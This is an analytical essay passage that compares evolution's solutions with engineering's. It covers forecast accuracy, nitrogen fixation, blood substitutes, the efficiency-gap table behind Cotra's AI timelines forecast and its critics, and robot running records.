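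Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to find forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and paid the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb used only their non-fiction and collected 475 files, about a third of it. It graded each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty. Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of these right and Heinlein about 35%, though some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that nobody would travel through time.

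The programmer Dan Luu disputes this scoring. Karnofsky left out near misses, but Luu counts them as misses. If a writer made 40 correct predictions, 40 wrong ones and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method would give 50% and Luu's 40%. Luu also objects that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong. He still expects the three writers to score well above the futurists he studied.

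Those futurists came from a list on Wikipedia, and none whose predictions were precise enough to score got more than 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 86%, but when Luu checked the list of predictions behind an article that repeated the claim, he found 7% were accurate. He writes that futurists tend to make many predictions and count only the successes. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right can publish an impressive list of 20 despite being wrong 96% of the time.

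How ratings are combined can also change the result. Volunteers rated 105 predictions Kurzweil had made about 2019, and Karnofsky's source reported that 12% of all the ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true.

| Forecasts | Scored by | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 | Albright's panel | About 45% |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 | Hines | 49%, or 74% with near misses |
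| Japan's first five surveys | Expert panels, in Yokoo | About 70%, including partly realised |
| Asimov and Clarke | Arb, in Karnofsky | About half each |
| Heinlein | Arb, in Karnofsky | About 35% |
| Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, a physicist | Luu | 3% |

Accuracy rates vary just as widely in other reviews. Karnofsky cites two papers with overall rates of 76% and 37%. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from that period had come true or were on the way, and that experts did little better than anyone else. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that short-range forecasts and those using quantitative methods were more accurate.

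Even scorers using the same rules disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score some of Asimov's predictions on Arb's scale. Of the ten predictions that could be matched to Arb's, the model gave the same score on only seven.

We can't get a single success rate for engineers from these reviews, but missed goals are common in all of them and usually outnumber successes when no partial credit is given.

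### Which failures count against design

An unmet engineering goal counts against design in a comparison with evolution only if evolution has solved the same problem. In that case, the laws of physics can't explain the failure, because an organism already does what the engineers were trying to do.

Human hibernation and a general household robot were both promised and have not arrived. Robots still often fail at housework in unfamiliar homes. Artificial muscle has arrived only in part. In 2014 researchers made coiled fibres from fishing line that could lift about 100 times as much as human muscle of the same length and weight. But the fibres turned only about 1% of the heat supplied into work, while muscle turns 20% or more of food energy into work.

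The lack of fusion power plants and flying cars is evidence that engineers can be too optimistic, but it doesn't put evolution ahead. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laser experiment got more energy out of its fuel than the lasers had put in, but in 2026 no plant supplied fusion power to a grid, and no organism uses fusion either.

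Whether evolution has met a goal can depend on how someone describes the goal. People wanted flying cars to carry four passengers, which no bird can do. But an admirer of nature might call a duck a flying car because it can walk, swim and take off without a runway.

### Nitrogen fixation at ordinary temperature and pressure

Plants need nitrogen, but they can't use the nitrogen gas in the air because a very strong triple bond holds its two atoms together. Some bacteria can break this bond with an enzyme called nitrogenase and make ammonia in ordinary soil.

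Engineers have made ammonia on an industrial scale since 1913, using a process developed by Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The iron catalyst works too slowly unless it is hot, usually at 400–500 °C, but heat also pushes the reaction back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. High pressure, typically 100 to 300 atmospheres, pushes it towards ammonia, because making ammonia turns four molecules of gas into two. Ammonia plants therefore tend to be large and expensive.

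Hopes of making ammonia without high heat and pressure rose in 1965, when chemists in Toronto found a metal compound that could bind nitrogen gas. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, the crop scientist Norman Borlaug described a dream in which wheat, rice and maize got nitrogen at no cost from bacteria that scientists had developed by 1990.

Chemists have come close to matching the enzyme's speed. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock reported a molybdenum catalyst that worked at room temperature but made only about eight molecules of ammonia before it stopped. In 2019 a team in Tokyo reached 4,350, at about 117 a minute, which is within the enzyme's range. However, the reaction consumed three units of samarium diiodide, an expensive chemical, for every molecule of ammonia, or about 71 tonnes for each tonne of ammonia.

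Other researchers tried to make ammonia with electricity. Many experiments produced so little that it could have come from contamination, since air, breath and laboratory gloves can all contain ammonia. In 2019 Suzanne Andersen and colleagues tested several reported methods and confirmed only one, which uses lithium. That method needs at least 3 volts, or about 870 kJ of electricity per mole of ammonia, while a good Haber–Bosch plant uses about 480 kJ per mole in total, including the natural gas that supplies its hydrogen.

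Borlaug's dream of nitrogen-fixing cereals hasn't come true either. In 1972 Ray Dixon and John Postgate moved the genes for nitrogen fixation from one bacterium to another, but cereals are harder because nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, needs many genes working together and oxygen destroys it. Companies now sell bacteria meant to supply some of a maize plant's nitrogen. When American agronomists tested several such products at 61 sites, yields rose at only two. In 2026 farmers still couldn't buy a cereal that fixes its own nitrogen, and nearly all manufactured ammonia was still made at high temperature and pressure.

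Evolution has done better than engineering on the goal as stated, but its lead is smaller than it sounds. Nitrogenase uses at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and eight electrons for each molecule of nitrogen. If ATP is counted at 50 kJ per mole and the electrons as the hydrogen they could have made, the total is about 880 kJ per mole of ammonia, nearly twice what a good factory uses. Fertilizer from these factories helps grow food for nearly half the world's people. Evolution hasn't produced a self-fertilizing wheat either, and even beans rely on bacteria in their roots.

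### A substitute for blood

A blood substitute, in the usual sense, only has to carry oxygen, the main job of red blood cells. It would be useful because donated red cells need refrigeration, usually last about six weeks, and have to match the patient's blood type.

Researchers have tried two main approaches to making a blood substitute. One uses perfluorocarbons, liquids that dissolve a lot of oxygen. In 1966 Leland Clark and Frank Gollan kept mice alive while they breathed such a liquid, and two years later Robert Geyer replaced the blood of rats with a perfluorocarbon mixture. The other approach uses haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells. Companies such as Biopure and Northfield Laboratories began work on it in the mid-1980s, when fear of HIV in donated blood made a substitute seem urgent.

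The perfluorocarbon oxygen carrier Fluosol won US approval in 1989 for use during a heart procedure, but its maker withdrew it in 1994. Haemoglobin fills almost completely with oxygen in the lungs, whereas a perfluorocarbon takes up oxygen in proportion to the pressure of the oxygen. In someone breathing ordinary air, a litre of blood carries about 200 ml of oxygen, but a litre of Fluosol would carry about 10 ml. Patients therefore had to breathe almost pure oxygen.

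Haemoglobin splits in half outside its cell and can damage the kidneys, a problem chemists learned to prevent by linking the halves together. The protein also removes nitric oxide, a gas that keeps blood vessels open. In a trial of Baxter's haemoglobin product HemAssist on badly injured patients, 24 of the 52 who received it died within 28 days, compared with 8 of the 46 who received salt water. In a later trial of Northfield's similar product PolyHeme with 714 patients, 13.4% of those assigned to it died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the control group.

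In 2008, Charles Natanson and colleagues combined 16 trials of five haemoglobin-based blood substitutes. Patients given the substitutes had a 30% higher risk of death than control groups and 2.7 times the risk of a heart attack. Critics objected that the products and patients differed too much to combine. The added risk also matters less for patients who can't get blood. South Africa approved one of the substitutes, Biopure's Hemopure, in 2001, but Biopure and another maker, Northfield, both failed in 2009.

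Newer blood substitutes put the haemoglobin back inside a membrane, as natural red cells do. A Japanese team reported in 2022 that it had given up to 100 ml of such particles to healthy volunteers. Researchers in Britain announced the same year that they had transfused a few millilitres of lab-grown red cells. A unit of donated blood contains about two trillion red cells, roughly what one adult's bone marrow makes in ten days. In 2026 routine transfusions still depended on donors.

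Artificial blood is a clearer failure of design than nitrogen fixation, because engineers have no better way to do the same job on a large scale. Blood banks meet the need by collecting and storing natural blood, which is a product of evolution.

### Things experts called impossible

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake, dismissing goals that engineers go on to reach. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. In October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, The New York Times estimated that a working one might take one million to ten million years, based on how long evolution might need to give a bird wings. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the newspaper published that estimate.

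The astronomer Simon Newcomb had made a more serious argument in 1901. If every dimension of a flyer doubles, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so it has to fly √2 times as fast to stay up. If its glide ratio stays the same, it also needs √2 times as much power per kilogram, and in general the power needed per kilogram rises with the sixth root of weight.

The scaling was right, but it didn't make flight impossible. The loaded Wright Flyer weighed about 340 kg, some 40 times as much as an albatross. The sixth root of 40 is about 1.85, so by this argument the Flyer needed less than twice as much power per kilogram as the bird. A light petrol engine could supply that.

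Cloning also took experts by surprise. Yokoo reports that Japan's sixth survey asked when scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells, and the experts predicted 2015. Scientists had already done it by then, because Dolly the sheep was born in July 1996, but they did not announce her until February 1997, just after the survey. Yokoo blames the survey method, which reports the middle opinion and hides the views of the few people who expect a breakthrough. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* reports that the success of mobile phones and computers also surprised even some of their promoters.

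These stories are a selected sample too. People repeat Kelvin's remark because he was wrong, but few mention the Paris Academy of Sciences' correct decision in 1775 to stop considering perpetual motion machines. Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Pessimists' mistakes make better stories, but pessimists seem to have been no less accurate than optimists overall.

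### Whether nature's lead is shrinking

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that "with every passing decade, that balance tips further" towards technology. One way to check this is to list jobs that organisms did better than machines at the time and see how machines have done at them since.

| Nature's lead in 2007 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Closed on a standard test by 2015 |
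| Playing Go | Closed in 2016 |
| Holding a written conversation | Largely closed |
| Detecting a faint vapour in a collected sample | Closed for some substances by 2012 |
| Running 100 metres | Closed against people in 2026, open against cheetahs |
| Finding a faint source of smell in the field | Open |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Open, but narrowing |
| Finding the way home with an insect's size and power | Open |
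| Healing many kinds of damage | Open |
| Fixing nitrogen cheaply in ordinary conditions | Open |
| Replacing red blood cells | Open |
| Copying itself at the size of a butterfly | Open |

Four of the 12 leads have closed or largely closed, one has closed only in comparison with people, and seven remain open. Some leads closed in each of the two decades since Yudkowsky wrote, so he was right about the direction. The one lead he named himself, the self-replicating butterfly, is still open after 19 years.

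The list is not a random sample, and adding more board games or bodily functions would change the count. The pattern of which leads have closed may be more reliable than the proportion that have. Three of the four closed leads involve processing information, while most of the open ones require machines to work with materials, often on a very small scale. Albright's panel found a similar divide between computing and everything else in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. A single rate of progress would therefore be misleading, because engineers could close nature's remaining leads in thinking long before they can replace a red blood cell.

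Yudkowsky's claim is also fairly safe, since engineers can improve a machine within months while most animals barely change in a decade. Bacteria are an exception. Doctors in Britain began using methicillin, a modified penicillin, around 1959, and researchers had reported resistant bacteria by 1961. Insects have also evolved resistance to one pesticide after another. In these cases evolution can overcome a new drug or pesticide within a few years, so engineers need to keep developing new ones to stay ahead.

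## Earlier attempts to compare evolved and engineered solutions across many problems

A few people have compared evolved and engineered solutions across many problems, instead of collecting examples that favor one side. Some asked how the two kinds of solution differ. Others tried to measure the gap between them, and a well-known AI forecast used one set of these measurements.

### How the methods differ

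In 1998 the biologist Steven Vogel published *Cats' Paws and Catapults*, a book comparing nature's mechanical designs with people's. The biochemist William Reville describes it in his Irish Times article *A natural challenge to human designs*. Evolution and engineering work so differently that there is no reason to expect nature's designs always to be better, or every human design to have a natural precedent. Vogel pointed out that wheels on axles, metal as a structural material and long ropes twisted from short fibres are absent or very rare in nature.

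The comparison is useful as an attempt to explain each difference. Rough ground is a common explanation for the lack of wheeled animals, but it can't explain why fish and birds have no propellers, which would work at least as well as fins and wings. The bacterial flagellum works like a propeller, but only on a microscopic scale.

The difference between engines and muscles has a clearer explanation. Most engines exploit a difference in temperature, and the largest share of heat that any such engine can turn into work is

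1 − T_c / T_h

where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides in kelvin. Steam at 600 °C and a condenser at 30 °C allow up to 65%. A body at 37 °C in a room at 20 °C would allow about 5%. Muscles avoid this limit by turning chemical energy into work without using heat as an intermediate step. Engineers therefore have an advantage with heat engines that they may not have elsewhere, which is a reason to be wary of any average gap between design and evolution.

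In 2006 Julian Vincent and colleagues tried to count the differences between evolved and engineered solutions in *Biomimetics: its practice and theory*. They used TRIZ, a method that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller developed by studying patents. It treats a problem as a conflict, such as a part that gets heavier as it gets stronger, and lists 40 general principles for resolving conflicts. Vincent's team analyzed about 500 biological phenomena in the same way, which gave them around 2,500 conflicts.

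"Biomimetics: its practice and theory" (2006) found only 12% similarity between the principles biology and technology use to solve problems. Engineers mostly solve problems by changing energy use, while organisms rely more on information and structure.

The 12% figure measures how similar the solutions are, not which are better. It also depends on the team's judgement about which principle each organism illustrates, and it would be more informative alongside a baseline, such as the similarity between two branches of engineering. Both sets of examples were also already selected, because the patents described inventions that somebody thought worth protecting and the organisms belonged to lineages that survived.

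### A table of nine gaps

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI for Open Philanthropy drew on a short document that tried to directly measure the gap between evolved and engineered solutions. The document is unsigned and undated, but people usually attribute it to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report. It links to an article from August 2018 and treats a camera from 2003 as about 15 years old, so it probably dates from 2018 or 2019.

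The author asked how much energy or mass each solution needs to reach a given level of performance. The table gives all nine results in orders of magnitude, with the calculations behind them. A payback period is the time a device takes to collect or store as much energy as it took to make.

| Artefact | Compared with nature | Metric | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | 3 worse | Energy cost | About 170 watts, against a guess of 0.5 for the kidneys |
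| Artificial heart | 1–2 worse | Energy cost | Under 50 watts, against 2.5 for the heart |
| Solar power | 1 better | Efficiency | Share of sunlight captured by panels and by plants |
| Solar power | 4 worse | Payback period | About 4,000 days, against half a day for fast-growing water plants |
| Chemical energy storage | 2 worse | Payback period | About 20,000 hours for plants that make liquid gas, against 12 for a liver |
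| V100 graphics chip | 1–2 worse | Operations per watt | 300 times worse than the brain, then adjusted |
| V100 graphics chip | 4 worse | Energy cost of manufacture | Price of the chips converted into energy, against the food energy in a brain |
| Photodetector | 3–4 worse | Overall performance for a given power | A 2003 camera, against the human eye |
| Locomotion | 2 worse | Energy cost | No calculation given |

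The author concluded that artefacts are typically two to three orders of magnitude less efficient than their biological counterparts, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further two to four orders of magnitude. The gap seemed surprisingly small and consistent. The author also wanted to know more about how the gaps are distributed and to see a more serious attempt at a representative sample, but admitted that it is hard to say what "representative" means here.

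The nine results vary more than this suggests, from ten times better than nature to 10,000 times worse. They cover only seven problems because solar power and the chip each appear twice. The median result is two orders of magnitude worse than nature, counting each range at its midpoint.

The calculations in the text also don't always match the table. The chip's manufacturing cost is about five orders of magnitude worse in the text, but four in the table. For energy storage, 20,000 hours is about 1,700 times as long as 12 hours, or three orders of magnitude, but the table has two. Solar panels are only a little more efficient than photosynthesis in the text, but ten times as efficient in the table.

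### Rechecking the kidney

The dialysis row relies on a guess about how much power the kidneys use. The author reasoned that kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's mass and so probably use about 0.5% of its 80 watts, or roughly half a watt. But organs differ greatly in how much energy they use per kilogram. The standard figure for kidneys, from the nutrition researcher Marinos Elia (1992), is 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day. At that rate, two kidneys weighing 310 g together use about 136 kilocalories a day, or 6.6 watts, which is 13 times the guess.

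With this correction, the dialysis machine uses about 26 times as much energy as the kidneys, instead of 340 times as much.

Another correction widens the gap again. The author assumed that ten hours of dialysis a week does the same work as the kidneys, but ordinary dialysis, averaged over the week, clears waste from the blood at only about a tenth of the rate of healthy kidneys. To do equal work, the machine would need roughly 260 times as much energy as the kidneys. The original estimate was close to this only because two large errors nearly cancel.

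A dialysis machine uses much of its power to heat water. Dialysis typically uses half a litre of fluid a minute, and warming that from 10 °C to 37 °C takes about 940 watts, a third to a half of the 2–3 kilowatts the author assumed. The rest of the body keeps the kidneys warm, and nobody counts that heat as part of the kidneys' energy use. Whether to count it is another question about the system boundary.

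Elia's figures also change the heart row. By those figures, a 330 g heart uses about 7 watts, so a machine that draws less than 50 watts uses at most about seven times as much, which is under one order of magnitude.

The locomotion row is harder to check because the author gave no calculation. One common measure is the cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues put it at about 0.2 for a walking person, 3.2 for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO and 0.2 for a simple robot they had built to walk efficiently. For the same weight and distance, ASIMO therefore used about 16 times as much energy as a person, and the simple robot used about the same amount as a person. Neither result is close to the table's factor of 100.

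### What the table leaves out

The author noticed a selection effect in the choice of organs. An artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody invests in building it and there is nothing to compare. Biologists also don't understand many of the liver's functions well enough for anyone to copy them, and the author worried that this might be true of exactly the hardest things biology does.

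This filter could explain why the gaps looked small and consistent. Suppose the true gaps for 100 organs were spread evenly between zero and six orders of magnitude, and engineers attempted only the organs where they could get within three. The average gap among the attempts would be 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 3 across all 100 organs. The gaps among the attempts would also be half as spread out, so someone who saw only the attempts would think the gaps were more consistent than they are.

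The metrics, by contrast, favour nature because engineers usually try to save money rather than energy or mass. At an assumed price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a dialysis patient costs about $75 a year, while the treatment can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so engineers have little reason to make the machine use less electricity. A computer that used 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost only about a dollar an hour to power.

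The manufacturing figures convert prices into energy at the same five cents, so they count wages, profits and patents as energy. The author estimated that building a brain takes only 2 kilowatt-hours, mainly the food energy in its fat and protein. That estimate leaves out the years of meals a brain needs before it can do an adult's job, while a chip's price covers everything its makers had to pay for.

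The comparison between cameras and eyes involves a different kind of selection, because it combines figures that the eye can't reach all at once. The study the author used took the eye's sharpness from the centre of its view, its speed from coarse flickering patterns, and its limit in dim light from the point where colour vision fails. Multiplying these figures together put most cameras about six orders of magnitude behind the eye and the best-balanced camera four to five. The author thought this too generous to the eye and reduced the gap to three or four.

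### How Cotra used the comparison

Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. The estimate depended on how large a machine must be to do a job similar to the brain's.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Cotra how nature could do better than people, who are so much cleverer. Cotra replied that people have had far less time. She said a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had billions of years to work on eyes. She acknowledged that the comparison depends on the metric, since solar panels capture more energy than leaves but cost far more to make.

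She then combined two adjustments. A useful system might not need all of the brain's abilities, which would make it about ten times smaller. But engineers' designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which would make it about a hundred times larger. Together, these adjustments put her middle estimate at ten times the size of the brain.

Cotra also compared AI programs with animals. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. The blog questioned how the two could be judged equally impressive, since bees don't play StarCraft. But this comparison did depend on how good AI was at the time, unlike the comparisons involving the kidney and the leaf.

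The table also influenced another part of the forecast. One of Cotra's approaches estimated the computation needed to train an AI from the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that summarised the report, gives a starting figure of about 10²⁷ and a final one of 10²⁸. It explains that the starting figure seemed far too low, partly because the things people build are generally less efficient than those in nature. Cotra gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

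The effect of the factor of ten on the forecast date was modest. Cotra expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6 times a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes

ln 10 / ln 3.6 ≈ 1.8 years

so leaving out the factor would have moved the date forward by about two years. Her estimates of the computation needed spanned 22 orders of magnitude in all.

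### Criticism of the constant gap

One critic, who had called the argument crazy, later explained that the worrying part was the idea of a roughly constant gap between natural and artificial designs in every field. So far the only support was a few pages of rough estimates. The critic asked for:

- an exact rule for choosing metrics, clear enough for somebody else to apply
- a reason for comparing the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, instead of comparing how much computation each needs for training
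- more precise estimates and more artefacts
- the same comparison for earlier dates, such as 1950 and 2000
- a theory of why the gap should be constant.

The document's historical notes allow a rough version of the check on dates. By its estimate, chips had improved by about three orders of magnitude in operations per watt since 2000. The gap between chips and the brain, which is one to two orders of magnitude in the table, would therefore have been four to five in 2000. Cameras had improved by only one to two orders of magnitude since the early 1990s. Fields that progress at such different speeds can have similar gaps only temporarily.

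The critic also sketched a theory. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, each might cover a certain fraction of the possible designs, and the difference between those fractions might determine the gap between their results in every field. But solar cells are close enough to their physical limits that no future cell could be ten times as efficient. The theory also treats evolution and engineering as separate searches, although engineers can copy nature, as they partly did with neural networks.

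The critic didn't blame Open Philanthropy for not doing this work, because few people could do it and most of them had more important things to do.

### The forecast six years later

Cotra's middle estimate for the arrival of such AI was around 2050. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that this no longer seemed plausible, although most of the report's assumptions had held up well. It relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data since 2020. Effective computation had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the forecast 3.6. When Crox put the real figures into a later version of the model, the middle estimate moved to 2030.

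The largest error was in how fast algorithms improve, which Cotra had assumed was about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Her main source had found that the computation a program needed to match the image-recognition results of 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed even slower progress than that, partly because a narrow task with a clear target seemed easier to improve on than general ability.

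Later research found the opposite. Progress can look ten times slower on an easy task, where researchers have already made most of the gains, than on a hard one. Cotra had admitted spending less time on this part than on any other. The forecast therefore went wrong mainly because she judged a whole field by one unrepresentative example.

The follow-up didn't test the factor of ten, since nobody has yet established how large a machine must be to equal a brain. But it prompted a new objection to the table, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that engineers were about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind nature and used this to judge the algorithms of 2020. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of her reference points, such as kidneys and leaves, had little to do with algorithms and would have given much the same answer 20 years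 earlier or later.

The chip is an exception because its gap was changing quickly, but that gap measures hardware, so the objection still applies. An estimate of how good algorithms were in 2020 has to come from something that changed between 2010 and 2020. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

### The claim that evolution is already optimal

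Others claim nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky, that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs. In an online debate, one defender of this view cited computation inside cells, the eye and the brain as examples. If this view is right, the theory behind the constant gap is wrong, because evolved designs are close to the best possible.

The eye is a reasonable example, since its rod cells can respond to a single photon. But three impressive organs aren't enough evidence that evolution does this reliably.

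An opponent in the debate offered photosynthesis as a counterexample. The best solar cells turn 39% of sunlight into electricity, while crops turn 3–6% into plant matter, so plants seemed to be about ten times worse. The defender replied that plants do much better at an earlier stage. About 53% of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths they can use, leaves absorb about 70% of that, and the first chemical steps keep about 76% of what remains:

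0.53 × 0.70 × 0.76 ≈ 0.28

Plants store up to 28% of the energy in sunlight in the molecules that power their cells. Using those molecules to make sugar loses about two-thirds of that energy, and plants use some of the sugar to stay alive.

| What counts as the plant's output | Share of sunlight | Advantage of a 39% solar cell |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-carrying molecules | Up to 28% | 1.4 times |
| Sugar | About 9% | 4 times |
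| Harvestable plant matter | 3–6% | 6.5 to 13 times |

The opponent stood by the original claim because plants waste much of the light they absorb in full sun. When light arrives faster than a leaf can use it, the surplus energy can damage the cells, so the leaf may release up to 80% of it as heat. Ordinary solar panels, however, turn only a little over 20% of sunlight into electricity, which would roughly halve every figure in the last column.

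None of these rows compares like with like, because a solar cell produces electricity and a plant stores energy. In 2011 a group of 18 scientists tried to make the comparison fairer by using solar electricity to split water into hydrogen, which is also a stored fuel. Scientific American's *Plants versus Photovoltaics* reports that this system captured about 10% of the year's sunlight, roughly three times the 3% or so that algae captured. The scientists didn't count the cost of either system or the land and water it needs.

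Being much less efficient than a rival wouldn't refute the claim that plants are Pareto-optimal, because the rival would have to be at least as good on every measure. Plants extract scarce carbon dioxide from the air, repair themselves and grow from seed, and no solar panel does any of this. But this defence works for almost anything. If two designs each have an even chance of winning on each of ten unrelated measures, the chance that either wins on all ten is only 1 in 512. By that standard most clumsy machines are Pareto-optimal too, so the claim means little until somebody specifies which measures count.

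A better test is whether a slightly different plant could outperform the existing one. Robert Blankenship, who led the 2011 analysis, pointed out that the two light-gathering systems in a leaf compete for the same visible light. A plant would be considerably more efficient if one system used other wavelengths.

Experiments have also improved on evolved traits. Leaves are slow to stop releasing surplus energy when a cloud passes over, so they waste light in the shade. In 2016 Johannes Kromdijk and colleagues reported that tobacco plants with three altered genes recovered faster and grew about 15% heavier in the field. This is evidence against the strong claim, although farmed plants get water and fertiliser and are protected from competitors, and the change might harm a wild plant in ways the experiment didn't measure.

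### The AI Impacts list

In December 2019 AI Impacts announced a broader project, to see whether regular patterns in how engineers catch up with evolution could help predict AI. The group planned to collect problems on which both engineers and evolution would do better if they could, and proposed 32 candidates:

| Kind of problem | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Movement | Flying, hovering, swimming, running, travelling long distances, travelling quickly, jumping, balancing |
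| Force and materials | Height of structure, piercing, applying compressive force, striking, tensile strength, adhesiveness, elasticity, heat insulation, picking heavy things up, joint activation |
| Organs | Pumping blood, breathing, liver function |
| Light and sound | Detecting, recording and producing each |
| Chemistry | Determining what a substance is made of, detecting chemicals in the air, toxicity |
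| Energy | Extracting energy from sunlight, storing energy |

For each problem, the group asked how long engineers took to reach half of evolution's best performance, to match it, and then to double or triple it. It also asked whether progress sped up or slowed down around the point where engineers matched evolution, and how much energy or mass the first machine to do so needed compared with the organism. Finally, it asked how long engineers then took to find a more efficient solution, and how closely their first successful design resembled nature's.

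These questions are more useful for forecasting than a table of gaps at one date. A gap of two orders of magnitude might close in ten years or in a hundred, and only a record of past performance can help tell which. Such a record would also have helped the critic who asked whether the gap was constant over time.

The list covers movement and the senses well but omits navigation, learning, healing and reproduction, which include some of the strongest cases for evolution. Several entries overlap, so scoring flying, hovering and travelling long distances separately might count one advantage three times. The rule that a problem must matter in both evolution and engineering excludes rockets and reactors, which is fair in a contest but makes engineers look less inventive than they are.

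The group also planned to use the best solutions it could readily find. As a result, adding one aircraft changed the winner of the flight comparison.

That comparison followed in December 2020, but the project's page still describes the work as in progress and without results. AI Impacts at least wrote its list of problems before collecting the data, so it couldn't have chosen them based on its own measurements, although in many cases it must have had a good idea whether the evolved or engineered solution would do better.

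## Eight comparisons drawn by a fixed rule

This section takes every fourth problem, in the published order, from the 32 on the AI Impacts list, to avoid picking cases that suit either side. It keeps all eight even where the evidence is poor. They are running, balancing, striking, liver function, detecting sound, determining the chemical composition of a substance, moving a joint and storing energy.

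Each problem gets two verdicts, one for best performance and one for performance per unit of mass or energy. Both are based on animals and machines of similar size where possible. Each verdict can be engineers, nature, near equal or not comparable.

"Near equal" means the figures for the two sides overlap, or a reasonable change in the method of measurement would reverse their order. If only one side can do the job, it wins on performance and the second verdict is "not comparable". If specialists have compared the two sides without measuring them, their judgement counts as weaker evidence.

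### Running

*Why animals can outrun robots*, a 2024 review by Burden, Libby and colleagues in *Science Robotics*, concludes that animals were much better runners than legged robots at the time. It counts walking and jumping as running, and compares runners on range (how far they can go on their own), agility (how well they speed up, jump and turn) and robustness (how well they cope with injury, heavy loads and rough ground).

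Ranger had the longest range of the robots, walking 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge. It used half as much energy per kilogram as a person walking the same distance. But Ranger walked on a smooth track, where a small rock could have tripped it, and a person has enough body fat to keep walking long after the robot's battery is empty. On robustness, the review notes that rhinoceros beetles can carry 30 times their own weight, and that many lizards and insects survive after shedding a limb to escape a predator.

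The overall ranking is partly a matter of judgement. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the review, Burden (2024) explains that the team had planned to score individual animals and robots, but the available measures of agility and robustness were inadequate. The team also didn't want to embarrass colleagues by ranking their robots.

Robots have become much faster since then. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, a 2023 review, put the top speed of Atlas, then one of the best humanoids, at 2.5 metres per second. In 2026 a humanoid made by the phone company Honor reached 14.5 metres per second in a test, according to Chinese state media reports cited in Gulf News' *Usain Bolt's 100m world record beaten* (2026). The table gives race results from BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) and, for the half-marathon, from WAM's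 *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026).

| Distance | Fastest robot | Human record | Robot's lead in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11% |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 13% |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s | 45% |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 14% |

The sprinting robots couldn't stop and ran into a padded wall at full speed. In the half-marathon, teams could pick up robots that fell, and the winner needed help after crashing near the finish, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). Popa reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) that robot builders consider sprinting the easy part of the problem.

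However, a cheetah weighs about as much as a person and is much faster than any of these robots, so nature wins on performance. The review's statement that animals are faster at every size holds at human size for cheetahs but not for people.

Animals also use less energy than robots for running, though the evidence is thin. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* estimates that a rat running as hard as it can uses about 7 watts. The robotic rats in its survey used 13.4 watts on average and moved more slowly. Ranger uses little energy when walking, but that doesn't show whether robots can run as efficiently as animals.

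The wording of the problem also favors nature, because the rule happened to draw a version that requires legs. Engineers who want to travel fast over land usually choose wheels, which *Terrestrial Bioinspired Robots* notes are efficient on prepared surfaces. "Traveling quickly" is a separate problem on the list, and engineers would win it with an ordinary car on a road.

### Good parts and poor runners

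Burden and colleagues asked whether animals run better than robots because they have better parts. The table gives some of their comparisons, taken from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024).

| Part | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy store | Usable energy, kWh/kg | 6.7 | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
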